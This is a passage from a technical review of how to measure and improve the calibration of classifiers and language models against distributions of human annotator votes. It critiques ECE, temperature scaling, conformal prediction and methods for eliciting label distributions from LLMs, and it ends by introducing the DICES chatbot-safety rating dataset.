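In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) start from the requirement that a model predicting the human distribution for every item should count as perfectly calibrated. They tested whether ECE meets this requirement on the SNLI half of ChaosNLI, using an "oracle" that outputs each pair's vote shares. The oracle's top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin, and its ECE is 1 minus the average vote share of the majority label.

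They compared the oracle with a RoBERTa model before and after temperature scaling. They also proposed three measures that compare a prediction directly with the votes on the same item:

- DistCE is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or half the Manhattan distance.
- EntCE is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes, so it is negative when the model is too certain.
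- RankCS is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the raters do.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | DistCE | EntCE (absolute) | RankCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three, mainly because ECE uses the majority label as the reference. Pavlovic and colleagues reject ECE for contested tasks for a different reason, which is that it uses only the top probability. But Baan and colleagues also computed a version that checks every label separately, and the oracle again did worst, with 16% against 10% for RoBERTa and 5% after temperature scaling.

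Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost 80% but its distance from the votes by only 15%, even though Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test data, which gives the method its best chance. On individual pairs, scaling led to fewer very large errors but also fewer predictions that were almost exactly right. The average entropy gap went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain on average.

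To find out how small the errors could realistically be, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each pair and treated those shares as a prediction. Two such draws had almost the same distribution of errors, with a KL divergence of 0.004 between them. RoBERTa's error distribution was much further from that of the draws, with a KL divergence of 0.688 before temperature scaling and 0.611 after. Because the 20 votes are part of the 100-vote target, their errors are about a fifth smaller than those of 20 votes from other annotators would be, but this is far too little to explain the difference.

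The paper calls total variation distance a proper scoring rule, which is true only when the target is the full distribution, not a few sampled votes.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Computing ECE against annotators' votes instead of the majority label stops it from unfairly penalizing the 60% model, but calibration is still a weak requirement. A model that predicts the dataset's average label distribution for every item is perfectly calibrated.

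The Brier score can be split into parts that separate the two qualities. For each label, sort the predictions into bins. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the mean prediction in a bin and the mean vote share there. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's mean vote share and the mean for the whole dataset, so it is high when the model sorts items into groups that people really do judge differently. Uncertainty is the variance of the vote shares across items, which no model can change. (The equation is exact when all the predictions in a bin are equal.)

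The earlier test set, in which 10% of people would call half the replies unsafe and 50% would call the other half unsafe, has an uncertainty of 0.08. With so many votes that sampling noise is negligible, the same three models would score as follows:

| Predicted "unsafe" shares | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
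| 0.3 for every reply | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The model that always predicts 0.3 is better calibrated than the one that predicts 0 and 0.4, but its Brier score is four times worse. The Brier score is the better guide here because adding 0.1 to each of the second model's predictions would correct them, while no correction can separate replies that all received the same prediction.

Kohli applied this split to DeBERTa models trained on ChaosNLI with different targets. The uncertainty was 0.247.

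| Training target | ECE against majority labels | Calibration error against votes | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.160 |
| Label smoothing (strength 0.3) | 0.099 | 0.012 | 0.161 |
| Soft labels | 0.098 | 0.005 | 0.171 |

The soft-label model is much better calibrated against the votes than the majority-label model, but the usual ECE makes it look nearly three times worse. Singh and colleagues argue that training on vote shares naturally improves calibration, and these numbers support them. Most of the improvement over majority labels, 0.028 out of 0.039, comes from calibration. The advantage over label smoothing comes more from resolution (0.010) than from calibration (0.007).

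A model that predicted every item's shares exactly would have a resolution of 0.247. The soft-label model falls short of this by 0.076, and sampling noise in the 100 votes explains at most 0.007 of the gap. Its remaining calibration error is 0.005. Nearly all of its error therefore comes from failing to tell items apart, and improving its calibration further would hardly help.

Resolution partly rewards a model for predicting which label is popular, so Kohli goes too far in saying that it measures exactly what entropy correlation captures. A model could have high resolution even on a dataset where everyone agreed about every item. This is probably why soft labels raised resolution by only 7% but entropy correlation by about a third.

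### Why temperature scaling picks too low a temperature

Developers usually fit the temperature on held-out majority labels. Tao and colleagues studied how this affects calibration against the votes. To measure it, they drew one vote per item from its vote shares, treated it as the correct label, and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins, then averaged the results over 100 rounds of drawing.

They began with an artificial dataset of points in three clusters. Everyone agrees about the two outer clusters. In the middle one, 70% of votes are for label 1 and 30% for label 2, so the majority label is always 1. They trained a small network on the majority labels and then applied three standard corrections, also fitted on majority labels.

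| Correction | ECE, majority labels | ECE, sampled votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Platt scaling adjusts each label's score with its own weight and offset, and histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy observed there. Both methods, like temperature scaling, made the model score better on the usual test and worse against the votes. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which sharpened predictions that were already too confident about the middle cluster. If the clusters are equally large, complete certainty about the middle one produces an error of 0.3 on a third of the points, or 10% overall. In that case, the corrected models had come close to the worst they could do without choosing wrong labels.

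The paper's first proposition explains the direction of the error. It considers a group of items with the same majority label, where a share q of people would choose that label and the model gives it a probability above q. On those items, the majority-label loss pulls the temperature down and the loss against the votes pulls it up, so the temperature fitted on majority labels is lower than the one fitted on votes.

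The result holds more widely than this. Let zₖ be the model's score for label k, c the majority label, and pₖ the vote shares. At temperature T, the loss on the majority label is log Σ exp(zₖ/T) − z_c/T, and soft cross-entropy is log Σ exp(zₖ/T) − Σ pₖzₖ/T. The second loss is larger than the first by

(z_c − Σ pₖzₖ)/T.

If the model scores the majority label highest, this difference is positive and shrinks as T rises, so adding it to the majority-label loss can only raise the best temperature. This holds even if the model is not overconfident and gets some items wrong, as long as the average of the numerator over all items is positive, which is true for almost any useful classifier.

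According to the second proposition, the error of a model fitted on majority labels grows with disagreement, where error is the gap between the top label's predicted probability and its share of the votes. The proof assumes that the majority's share falls as the entropy of the votes rises, which is nearly always true, and that the model's confidence is roughly independent of that entropy, which is doubtful. Models trained on majority labels usually have a positive entropy correlation, meaning they are somewhat less confident on contested items. Tao and colleagues remark that the result still holds, or is even conservative, when this assumption is violated. That is right if confidence rises with disagreement, but if confidence falls, the error grows more slowly than the proof suggests and could stop growing.

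The experiments still support the claim for the models tested. In all three pairings of dataset and network that the paper plots, the error rose steadily with the entropy of the votes. On ChaosNLI, the error was between 19 and 25 percentage points.

### Refitting on votes

To remedy this, Tao and colleagues fit the same kinds of correction to the votes, without retraining the model. They tested the method on four benchmarks with two networks each. The table gives the vote-based ECE for one network per benchmark. The "full matrix" correction replaces each score with a weighted sum of all the scores plus an offset.

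| Benchmark | Votes | No correction | Temperature, majority labels | Temperature, votes | Full matrix, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | real | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| ChaosNLI | real | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| ISIC 2019 | simulated | 25.9% | 18.7% | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| DermaMNIST | simulated | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% | 3.9% |

On the two benchmarks with real votes, the full matrix cut the error by 71% to 84% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The choice of target mattered much more than the flexibility of the correction. When fitted on majority labels, the full matrix did worse than a single temperature in seven of the eight settings, and a method that sets a separate temperature for each item did worse in all eight.

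The other two benchmarks are collections of skin images with synthetic annotators. Tao and colleagues generated nine votes per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one diagnosis with another. Every image with the same diagnosis therefore has the same annotator distribution, and no melanoma is harder for the synthetic annotators to recognise than any other. The results show that a correction can learn an average rate of confusion, but, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, they provide no evidence about individual images on which doctors disagree.

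As on CIFAR-10H, one randomly chosen vote per item was enough to fit the temperature on the other benchmarks. In every setting, the error was within 0.6 percentage points of the error from fitting to the full distribution, and about 250 CIFAR-10H images were enough to bring it below 2%. A project that already has a trained classifier can try this at little cost by collecting a few hundred new votes.

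The paper also offers a method for projects that have kept only majority labels. It measures the average probability the model assigns to labels other than the majority label, smooths all the labels by that amount, and fits the temperature to the smoothed labels. This cut the vote-based ECE by 9% to 77%. The method works when this average is close to the amount of human disagreement, which is not guaranteed. On ISIC 2019 with the second network, it chose a temperature of 3.98, while fitting to the votes gave 2.68.

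Differences between the best methods on ChaosNLI are probably too small to interpret. Vote-based ECE takes the absolute value of a noisy gap in each bin, so its average is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. With about 1,560 test pairs spread over up to ten bins, chance produces an error of roughly 2% to 3%. Noise is therefore a simpler explanation for why single votes did slightly better than full distributions (2.8% against 3.2%) than the paper's suggestion that randomness acts as a mild regulariser. Comparing each bin's mean prediction with its mean vote share, as Kohli does, removes the noise that comes from drawing votes.

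A method can also have a lower ECE but make worse predictions. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the model's top probability to the share of votes for that label, had the lowest vote-based ECE in six of the eight settings. Yet on ChaosNLI with RoBERTa, its Brier score was 0.549, worse than the 0.537 for ordinary temperature scaling on majority labels. Isotonic regression adjusts the top label's probability, which is the only probability this form of ECE evaluates.

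*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) finds the same bias but probably overstates it. Dogah fitted temperatures for three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each half of ChaosNLI. In all nine cases, the temperature fitted on majority labels gave a worse Brier score against the votes than the one fitted on votes. The average difference was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. Isotonic regression gave a similar pattern.

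Dogah fitted the temperature for majority labels on a separate validation set, but fitted the temperature for human votes on ChaosNLI itself, whose pairs Nie and colleagues had selected because people disagreed about them. The gap for language models therefore reflects both the change of target and the move to harder sentences. In five of the six language cases, the temperature fitted on ChaosNLI votes also gave a lower ECE against ChaosNLI's majority labels, which suggests that the target doesn't explain the whole gap. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same items, and the resulting Brier scores on ChaosNLI differed by only about 0.02. The two studies agree closely for images, where the selection problem is absent.

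### Averages over a dataset or measures per item

Baan and colleagues want to assess calibration item by item because an average over a bin can hide opposite errors on individual items, and the result depends on how researchers draw the bins. Tao and colleagues agree that majority-label ECE is unsound but defend the vote-based version because it describes what users experience. If a user compares many 90%-confidence predictions with one person's judgment on each, nine in ten should match. Tao and colleagues report the Brier score and log loss alongside vote-based ECE.

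Vote-based ECE meets the requirement that ordinary ECE fails, because the oracle's top probability equals the share of votes for its top label. The objection to averaging still applies, and the model that always predicts 0.3 shows that it is serious, so choosing between two models on vote-based ECE would be a mistake.

Averages are still useful for finding systematic bias. The model that predicts 0 and 0.4 has a fairly good Brier score, but a platform that added up the model's predictions would expect a third fewer objections than it received. Averages also need far fewer votes per item. A single vote is almost no evidence about whether 0.4 was the right prediction for one item, but one vote on each of 200 items predicted at 0.4 can show whether those predictions are too high on average.

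In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) try to get per-item measures without collecting 100 votes on each item. They asked two or three people to rate, on a continuous scale, how likely each ChaosNLI statement is to be true. They then converted each model's prediction to a single number, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.2 and contradiction as 0, and compared it with the human ratings. This method ranked five models, one of them with an untrained classifier, in the same order as a comparison with the full vote distributions.

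That works for natural language inference because people rarely split between entailment and contradiction on the same pair. It would fail for the harm item, where people form two opposing groups that the average doesn't show.

No model can be calibrated to both majority labels and votes on contested items. When an application needs low ECE against majority labels, Tao and colleagues suggest fitting the model to the votes and then applying ordinary temperature scaling. If the fit to the votes only adjusts a temperature, the second step exactly undoes it.

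### Visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, and several answers can be reasonable. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2024) tested two models on VQA 2.0, a dataset in which ten people answered each question and said whether they were confident. The table shows the results for BEiT3, the more accurate model, on 3,248 questions that received more than one distinct answer.

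| Temperature | ECE | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.094 | 1.701 | 0.436 |
| 0.6, chosen for accuracy | 0.039 | 3.232 | 0.488 |
| 2.0, chosen for human distributions | – | 0.647 | 0.340 |

Tuning the temperature for ECE more than halved the calibration error and nearly doubled the KL divergence. This is partly because the dataset's standard accuracy score gives an answer full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, so certainty about an answer with 30% support counts as perfectly calibrated. For LXMERT, an older and less accurate model, the temperature with the best ECE was 1.05, which had little effect.

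The size of the improvement at a temperature of 2.0 is less reliable. Lan and colleagues weighted each answer by the average confidence of the people who gave it, and apparently not by how many people gave it. If ten people are equally confident and eight say "green", one says "yellow" and one says "blue", all three answers get the same weight. This target is flatter than the annotator distribution, so a high temperature will bring the model's predictions closer to it. They also chose the temperature on the questions they used for testing, and 2.0 was the top of the range they had searched for the accuracy-based temperature. The damage from tuning to accuracy is probably real, since it agrees with the results on votes, but an ordinary count of answers might favour a temperature below 2.0.

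### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids the question of whether each probability is right. It outputs a set of labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. Suppose the target is 90% and there are 99 labelled calibration items:

1. For each calibration item, record the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Take the tenth-lowest of these 99 numbers as the threshold.
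3. For a new item, include every label whose probability is at least the threshold.

If the new item comes from the same source as the calibration items, its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest, in which case the set would exclude it. This reasoning holds for any model, though the sets will be larger if the model is poor.

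The guarantee covers only the kind of label used for calibration. In the earlier example, 60% of people would call each reply safe, and the model reports 60% every time. If calibration uses majority labels, all the recorded probabilities are 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 and every set contains only "safe". These sets always contain the majority label, but they cover only 60% of individual votes.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues found the same problem in a system for diagnosing skin conditions (*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, 2023). When they calibrated it on majority labels for 72% coverage, its coverage of the dermatologists' judgments fell short by 10% on average. They proposed Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which draws labels for each calibration item from the experts' distribution and calibrates on those. For the 60–40 replies, about 40% of the recorded probabilities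 would then be 0.4, so the threshold would drop to 0.4 and every set would contain both labels.

With one drawn label per item, the original guarantee holds, so the set contains a randomly drawn expert label with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted rate of misses. A single draw makes the threshold depend heavily on chance, so Stutz and colleagues also draw several labels per item, which gives steadier results. But several labels for one item are not independent evidence about new items, and the proven guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α, which is 80% instead of 90% when α is 0.1. In their experiments, coverage stayed close to 1 − α anyway. Setting aside some of the calibration data to correct the threshold nearly restores the guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gets the full 1 − α with several labels by replacing the p-values in the proof with e-values,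 a different measure of statistical evidence that keeps its guarantee when averaged.

The guarantee is also relative to the rule researchers use to combine the experts' opinions. The dermatologists ranked possible conditions, and Stutz and colleagues turned the rankings into probabilities by giving higher ranks more weight. Another rule would produce different sets with an equally valid guarantee.

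For safety decisions, the main weakness of a coverage guarantee is that it averages over items and raters. If 10% of people would object to each reply in a collection, sets that contain only "safe" cover 90% of the votes and satisfy a 90% guarantee without including the objection. Sets could satisfy a 95% guarantee and still omit the objection for half of the replies.

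## Language models asked for a distribution of answers

A classifier outputs a probability for each label, but a general-purpose language model outputs text. Researchers have four main ways to get a distribution over labels from it:

1. Token probabilities. The prompt lists the answers as A, B, C and so on. The researcher reads off the probability of each letter as the model's next token (a word or part of a word) and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.
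2. Repeated sampling. The researcher asks for one answer many times, or for a long list of answers, and counts them.
3. A stated distribution. The model writes out the percentages, such as "A: 25%, B: 75%".
4. Simulated raters. The model predicts each rater's answer separately, and the researcher adds up the predictions.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes using token probabilities as the de facto standard for surveying language models. But these probabilities measure how likely the model is to give each answer, whereas a distribution stated by the model is a prediction about people. A model that always judges a reply safe could still correctly predict that 40% of raters would disagree.

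The method also limits the choice of divergence. Token probabilities are practically never zero, but ten sampled answers will miss a label with a probability of 10% about 35% of the time, and a stated distribution can include "0%". Either kind of zero can make KL divergence infinite. The Brier score stays finite, and researchers can correct it for sampling. If the model's distribution is q, drawing n answers adds (1 − Σ qₖ²)/n to the expected score, which is 0.05 for ten answers and an even split between two labels.

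### How much the method changes the score

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the first three methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked models how a group, such as Democrats or the people of a country, would answer survey questions, and how likely its members were to read certain books. Some prompts also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the total variation distance from the human answers. Giving every answer an equal share results in a distance of 0.363.

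| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature-scaled | List of 30 answers | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |

GPT-4 ranks worst of the three models and GPT-3.5 best when they are scored on token probabilities, but the order is exactly reversed when they are scored on the distributions they state. These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The reversal is still a good reason to distrust any ranking based on one method.

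Token probabilities were also inaccurate when the prompt gave the correct distribution. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails were far from the coin's bias. The model came much closer when it wrote a list of 30 flips or stated the distribution directly.

Part of the gap between the last two columns is sampling noise. Thirty answers drawn from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. If this noise combined with GPT-4's other errors as independent errors usually do, it would raise a distance of 0.229 to about 0.26, more than half the way to 0.278. This estimate is rough, because a model writing a list can balance the answers as it goes.

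*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also found that stated distributions work better than sampling. It tested models on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot replies. The stated distribution was closer to the annotators' votes than the sampled one in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items.

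However, when sampling, they asked the model for the most likely human label. A model that correctly predicted a 60–40 split should then give the majority label all ten times. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7, and at 0.7 a 70–30 split becomes 77–23. The result is a good reason not to measure disagreement by asking this question repeatedly, but it does not show how well sampling would work if each prompt asked for one randomly chosen rater's answer.

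### Preference training and reasoning

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining). They usually then train it to follow instructions and to give replies that people prefer. This second stage makes token probabilities much worse at matching human answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets, mostly of human opinions and ratings. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.083 for the pretrained versions and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned version was worse in 20 of the 21 comparisons. (The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn.)

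Instruction-tuned models may still be able to predict disagreement. GPT-4 had also gone through preference training, and its stated distributions were much better than its token probabilities. For pretrained models, token probabilities may be the better method. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four pretrained models, using a set of US opinion questions. Token probabilities were closer to the human answers for all four models, even though the prompts for stated distributions included five worked examples.

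Ni and colleagues studied another kind of training, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. This training produces "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with preference-trained models built on the same base models. The preference-trained models either answered directly or first reasoned step by step, as instructed.

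The next table covers items on which a third to half of the raters were in the minority. It shows the average error in the predicted share of positive votes, using stated distributions and no worked examples, averaged over five model sizes. The last row shows a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares with squared error.

| Model | Chatbot preference | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
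|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained, direct answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Preference-trained, step by step | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| Reasoning model | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.094 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models worse at predicting disagreement, while step-by-step prompting helps preference-trained models. The reasoning models did worse than step-by-step prompting on all five datasets, but better than direct answers on four.

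A model can also score well on this test by predicting even splits, whether or not it can tell which items are contested. Predicting 50% for every contested item would give an error of at most 0.167, which is lower than every language-model average in the table. ModernBERT had the lowest error in the table, on chatbot preferences, but on randomly chosen items the correlation between its predicted variance and the variance of the human votes was 0.003.

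On random items, the reasoning models were closer to the votes in 62% of comparisons. Their predicted variance tracked human variance better in only 40%, which was not a significant difference. So the evidence suggests that these models were too certain about contested items, but not that they were worse at finding them.

Ni and colleagues examined 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and its preference-trained counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 concentrated on the annotation guideline, as if all raters would apply it the same way, while V3 considered raters with different backgrounds. This is a plausible explanation for the different predictions, and a prompt that describes several kinds of rater might correct R1's focus on the guideline.

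A small model trained on votes was often better than any of the prompted large language models. For hate speech, the variance correlation was 0.55 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa and at most 0.46 for a prompted language model. For chatbot preferences, however, DeBERTa's correlation was only 0.02, and the best language model's was 0.23.

Little of this evidence concerns the latest models. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open image-and-text models, mostly from 2025 and with at most 27 billion parameters. They used token probabilities to measure the models' judgments of whether a statement follows from a caption or from the captioned photograph. Two models matched the human majority on over 90% of the captions, although most of those items were labelled "neutral". The models' uncertainty only weakly tracked human uncertainty. None of these studies compares the methods on a frontier model released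 in 2026, so the gap between token probabilities and stated distributions may have changed.

### Simulating raters one at a time

The two leading systems in the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement predicted each rater's answer and then combined the predictions. The result of this approach depends on whether the system averages the predicted probabilities or each rater's most likely answer. If a model gives each of five raters a 60% chance of calling a reply ironic, averaging the probabilities gives 60% ironic, while averaging the most likely answers gives 100%.

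*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system, which mainly averages probabilities. Sorensen and Choi started with a pretrained Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. They trained it first on more than 40 datasets in which people's answers vary or the outcome is uncertain, then on the competition's own data. Both stages used cross-entropy loss on single answers. The model predicts a rating from the rater's demographics and as many of that person's earlier ratings as fit in the prompt, usually 16 to 35.

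They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Irony and inference scores are Manhattan distances, and the others are Wasserstein distances.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.422 | 0.746 | 1.20 | 0.449 |
| No demographics | 0.430 | 0.751 | 1.17 | 0.458 |
| Only one earlier rating | 0.448 | 0.851 | 2.27 | 0.484 |
| No training on the competition data | 0.486 | 0.963 | 1.15 | 0.446 |
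| No training on the other 40 datasets | 0.450 | 0.749 | 1.21 | 0.418 |
| Neither kind of training | 0.507 | 0.959 | 1.21 | 0.427 |

A rater's earlier answers helped much more than age, gender or nationality. Training on the competition data helped on the irony and sarcasm datasets, which have tens of thousands of ratings, but not on the two small datasets. Those have only 50 test items each, so small differences in their results mean little.

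For sarcasm and inference, Sorensen and Choi submitted an even mixture of the averaged probabilities and the averaged single answers, because it scored best on the development data. On a rating scale, the single answer was the median of each rater's predicted distribution, so the mixture puts less weight on extreme ratings than the averaged probabilities alone. This improves the Wasserstein score when an item has few votes, even if the probabilities were right. The mixture may also have scored better because the probabilities were too spread out, and the competition scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

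Ignatev and colleagues came second without training a model for this part of their work. They gave GPT-4o ten of a rater's earlier answers, took its most likely prediction for that rater, and counted these predictions across raters. This method scored 0.792 on sarcasm, close to the 0.800 of their small RoBERTa model trained on Wasserstein distance. On paraphrases, GPT-4o scored 1.12 and the RoBERTa model scored 1.59.

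The choice of examples mattered less than the choice of model. Picking examples that covered the rater's usual range of scores, rather than similar texts, improved GPT-4o's sarcasm score from 0.84 to 0.79. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 1.16 at best, no better than always predicting the most frequent distribution. On irony, Llama and Claude Haiku 3.5 both did clearly worse than that baseline. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to weak support for some of the languages.

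The models copied individual annotators' habits well. One paraphrase annotator used the score 0 far more than the others, and the predictions reproduced this. But the models often predicted unanimity on texts that looked straightforward, even though annotators disagreed about them. For example, one post recalls old coins from when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply asks, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic.

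Both teams also knew which raters had labelled each test item, which a safety project may not know. Suppose half the population always calls a certain kind of reply ironic and the other half never does. A system that has learned how each of the five raters votes can predict their votes exactly and get a Manhattan distance of zero. A system that predicts the true population share of 50% would score 0.375 on average. The competition therefore rewards predicting the votes of those particular raters. To estimate the annotator distribution, a project would have to simulate a representative sample of raters instead, and neither team tested that.

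### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Surveys provide far more answers per question than most annotation projects, which makes them good training data for distributions. The studies use different losses and scores:

| Study | Training loss | Main score for distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | KL on answer tokens | Wasserstein |
| Cao and colleagues | KL on answer tokens | Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein |
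| Sorensen and colleagues | cross-entropy on single answers | Jensen–Shannon |

Suh and colleagues trained models on 3,229 questions from US opinion polls, with separate answer distributions for 22 groups. On questions about new topics, training reduced the Wasserstein distance for Llama 2 7B from 0.173 to 0.106. Giving every answer an equal share would score 0.178, and resampling the human respondents gives 0.031. The distance fell by a similar proportion for groups that were not in the training data.

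Training with Wasserstein distance as the loss gave about the same Wasserstein distance on validation questions as training with KL, but a higher KL divergence. Survey shares are based on many respondents, so the bias from sparse votes hardly matters here, yet training on the test measure still brought no benefit.

Another of their experiments changed the target instead of the loss:

| Training target | New topics | A different survey |
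|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies of each question, answered in proportion to the shares | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Exact shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Apart from rounding, single answers and exact shares have the same best prediction under cross-entropy, so the last three rows should be close. Suh and colleagues estimate that rounding causes an error of about 0.01 with 50 copies and 0.005 with 100. All four gaps are smaller than that, although they argue that the advantage of exact shares is larger than rounding can explain. Training on exact shares still takes less compute, since the model sees each question once.

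Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models to predict how people in different countries answered the World Values Survey. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon score (higher is better) and the Wasserstein distance, averaged over new countries and new questions:

| Model | Jensen–Shannon score, before → after | Wasserstein, before → after |
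|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 0.765 → 0.812 | 0.101 → 0.075 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.613 → 0.823 | 0.136 → 0.067 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.721 → 0.826 | 0.100 → 0.075 |

Before fine-tuning, the pretrained Llama clearly beats Qwen on the Jensen–Shannon score, but the two are level on Wasserstein distance. After fine-tuning, Qwen is slightly ahead of the instruction-tuned Llama on Jensen–Shannon and behind it on Wasserstein, so the better model depends on which measure a study reports. Fine-tuning removed the disadvantage of instruction tuning, which suggests that the instruction-tuned model still had the information.

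Most of the improvement did not depend on the country. When Cao and colleagues put a random country in the test prompts, the instruction-tuned Llama's Jensen–Shannon score still rose from 0.613 to 0.786, compared with 0.823 with the correct country. The model had mostly learned what answers to such surveys look like in general. A safety project that fine-tunes a model to predict different groups of raters should run the same control before claiming that the model distinguishes between them.

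*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) also trains on answer tokens, as both studies do. It calls its loss KL divergence, but the formula is reverse KL. Reverse KL is less risky with large surveys, where few answers have a share of zero, than with five raters per item, so the direction is worth checking before using the method on annotation data.

Sorensen and colleagues trained models on individual answers, including prompts that contained many answers from the same person. They went through the data only once, which gives a model little chance to memorize individual answers. On datasets that were not in the training data, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.083 for the pretrained models to 0.069. It improved significantly in 10 of 21 comparisons and worsened in one. The trained models also gave over 90% of their probability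 to valid answers, up from about 50%. Rescaling the token probabilities hides this difference, so a study that rescales them should report the total probability of the valid answers before rescaling.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

Preference training usually uses a reward model that gives each chatbot reply one score. The logistic function converts the difference between two replies' scores into the predicted share of people who prefer the first reply. Siththaranjan and others (2023), Li and others (2024) and Zhang and others (2024) have worked on reward models that output a distribution instead of a single score.

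One score is not enough when a reply divides people. Suppose half of all raters would score reply A at 2 and half at −2, while everyone would score reply B at 0 and reply C at −1. Raters would then split evenly between A and B, so a single-score model has to give them the same score. But 73% of people would choose B over C, and only 61% would choose A over C. A distribution with two peaks can explain both A's tie with B and its 61% against C, which no single score for A can do.

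The tie between A and B looks the same as a tie between two replies that nobody feels strongly about. Only comparisons with other replies show that A is polarizing. If each reply appears in only one comparison, the reward model has to infer the split in opinion from similar replies in the data.

Li and others train with a loss from the optimal-transport family, which includes Wasserstein distance. If the targets were only a few raw votes per item, the unsquared distance would be biased against small minorities, as it usually is. Cross-entropy on individual preferences avoids this bias.

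Splits in people's preferences between chatbot replies are hard for language models to predict. When Sorensen and colleagues predicted individual users' choices between replies, their version of Gemma was better calibrated than the instruction-tuned version (an expected calibration error of 0.02 against 0.19) but less accurate (39% against 45%). Ni and colleagues found a variance correlation of 0.23, which is also low, although noise from the small number of votes per item would lower even a perfect model's score.

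## What safety datasets show about disagreement

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs, sentence pairs and surveys, and the harm item is invented. Several research groups have published real judgments of harm with individual votes, but few of their datasets have enough votes per item to show an annotator distribution clearly.

### DICES

DICES is the main exception. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply. In the DICES-990 part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. In DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States all judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of these raters in 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. They later removed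 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

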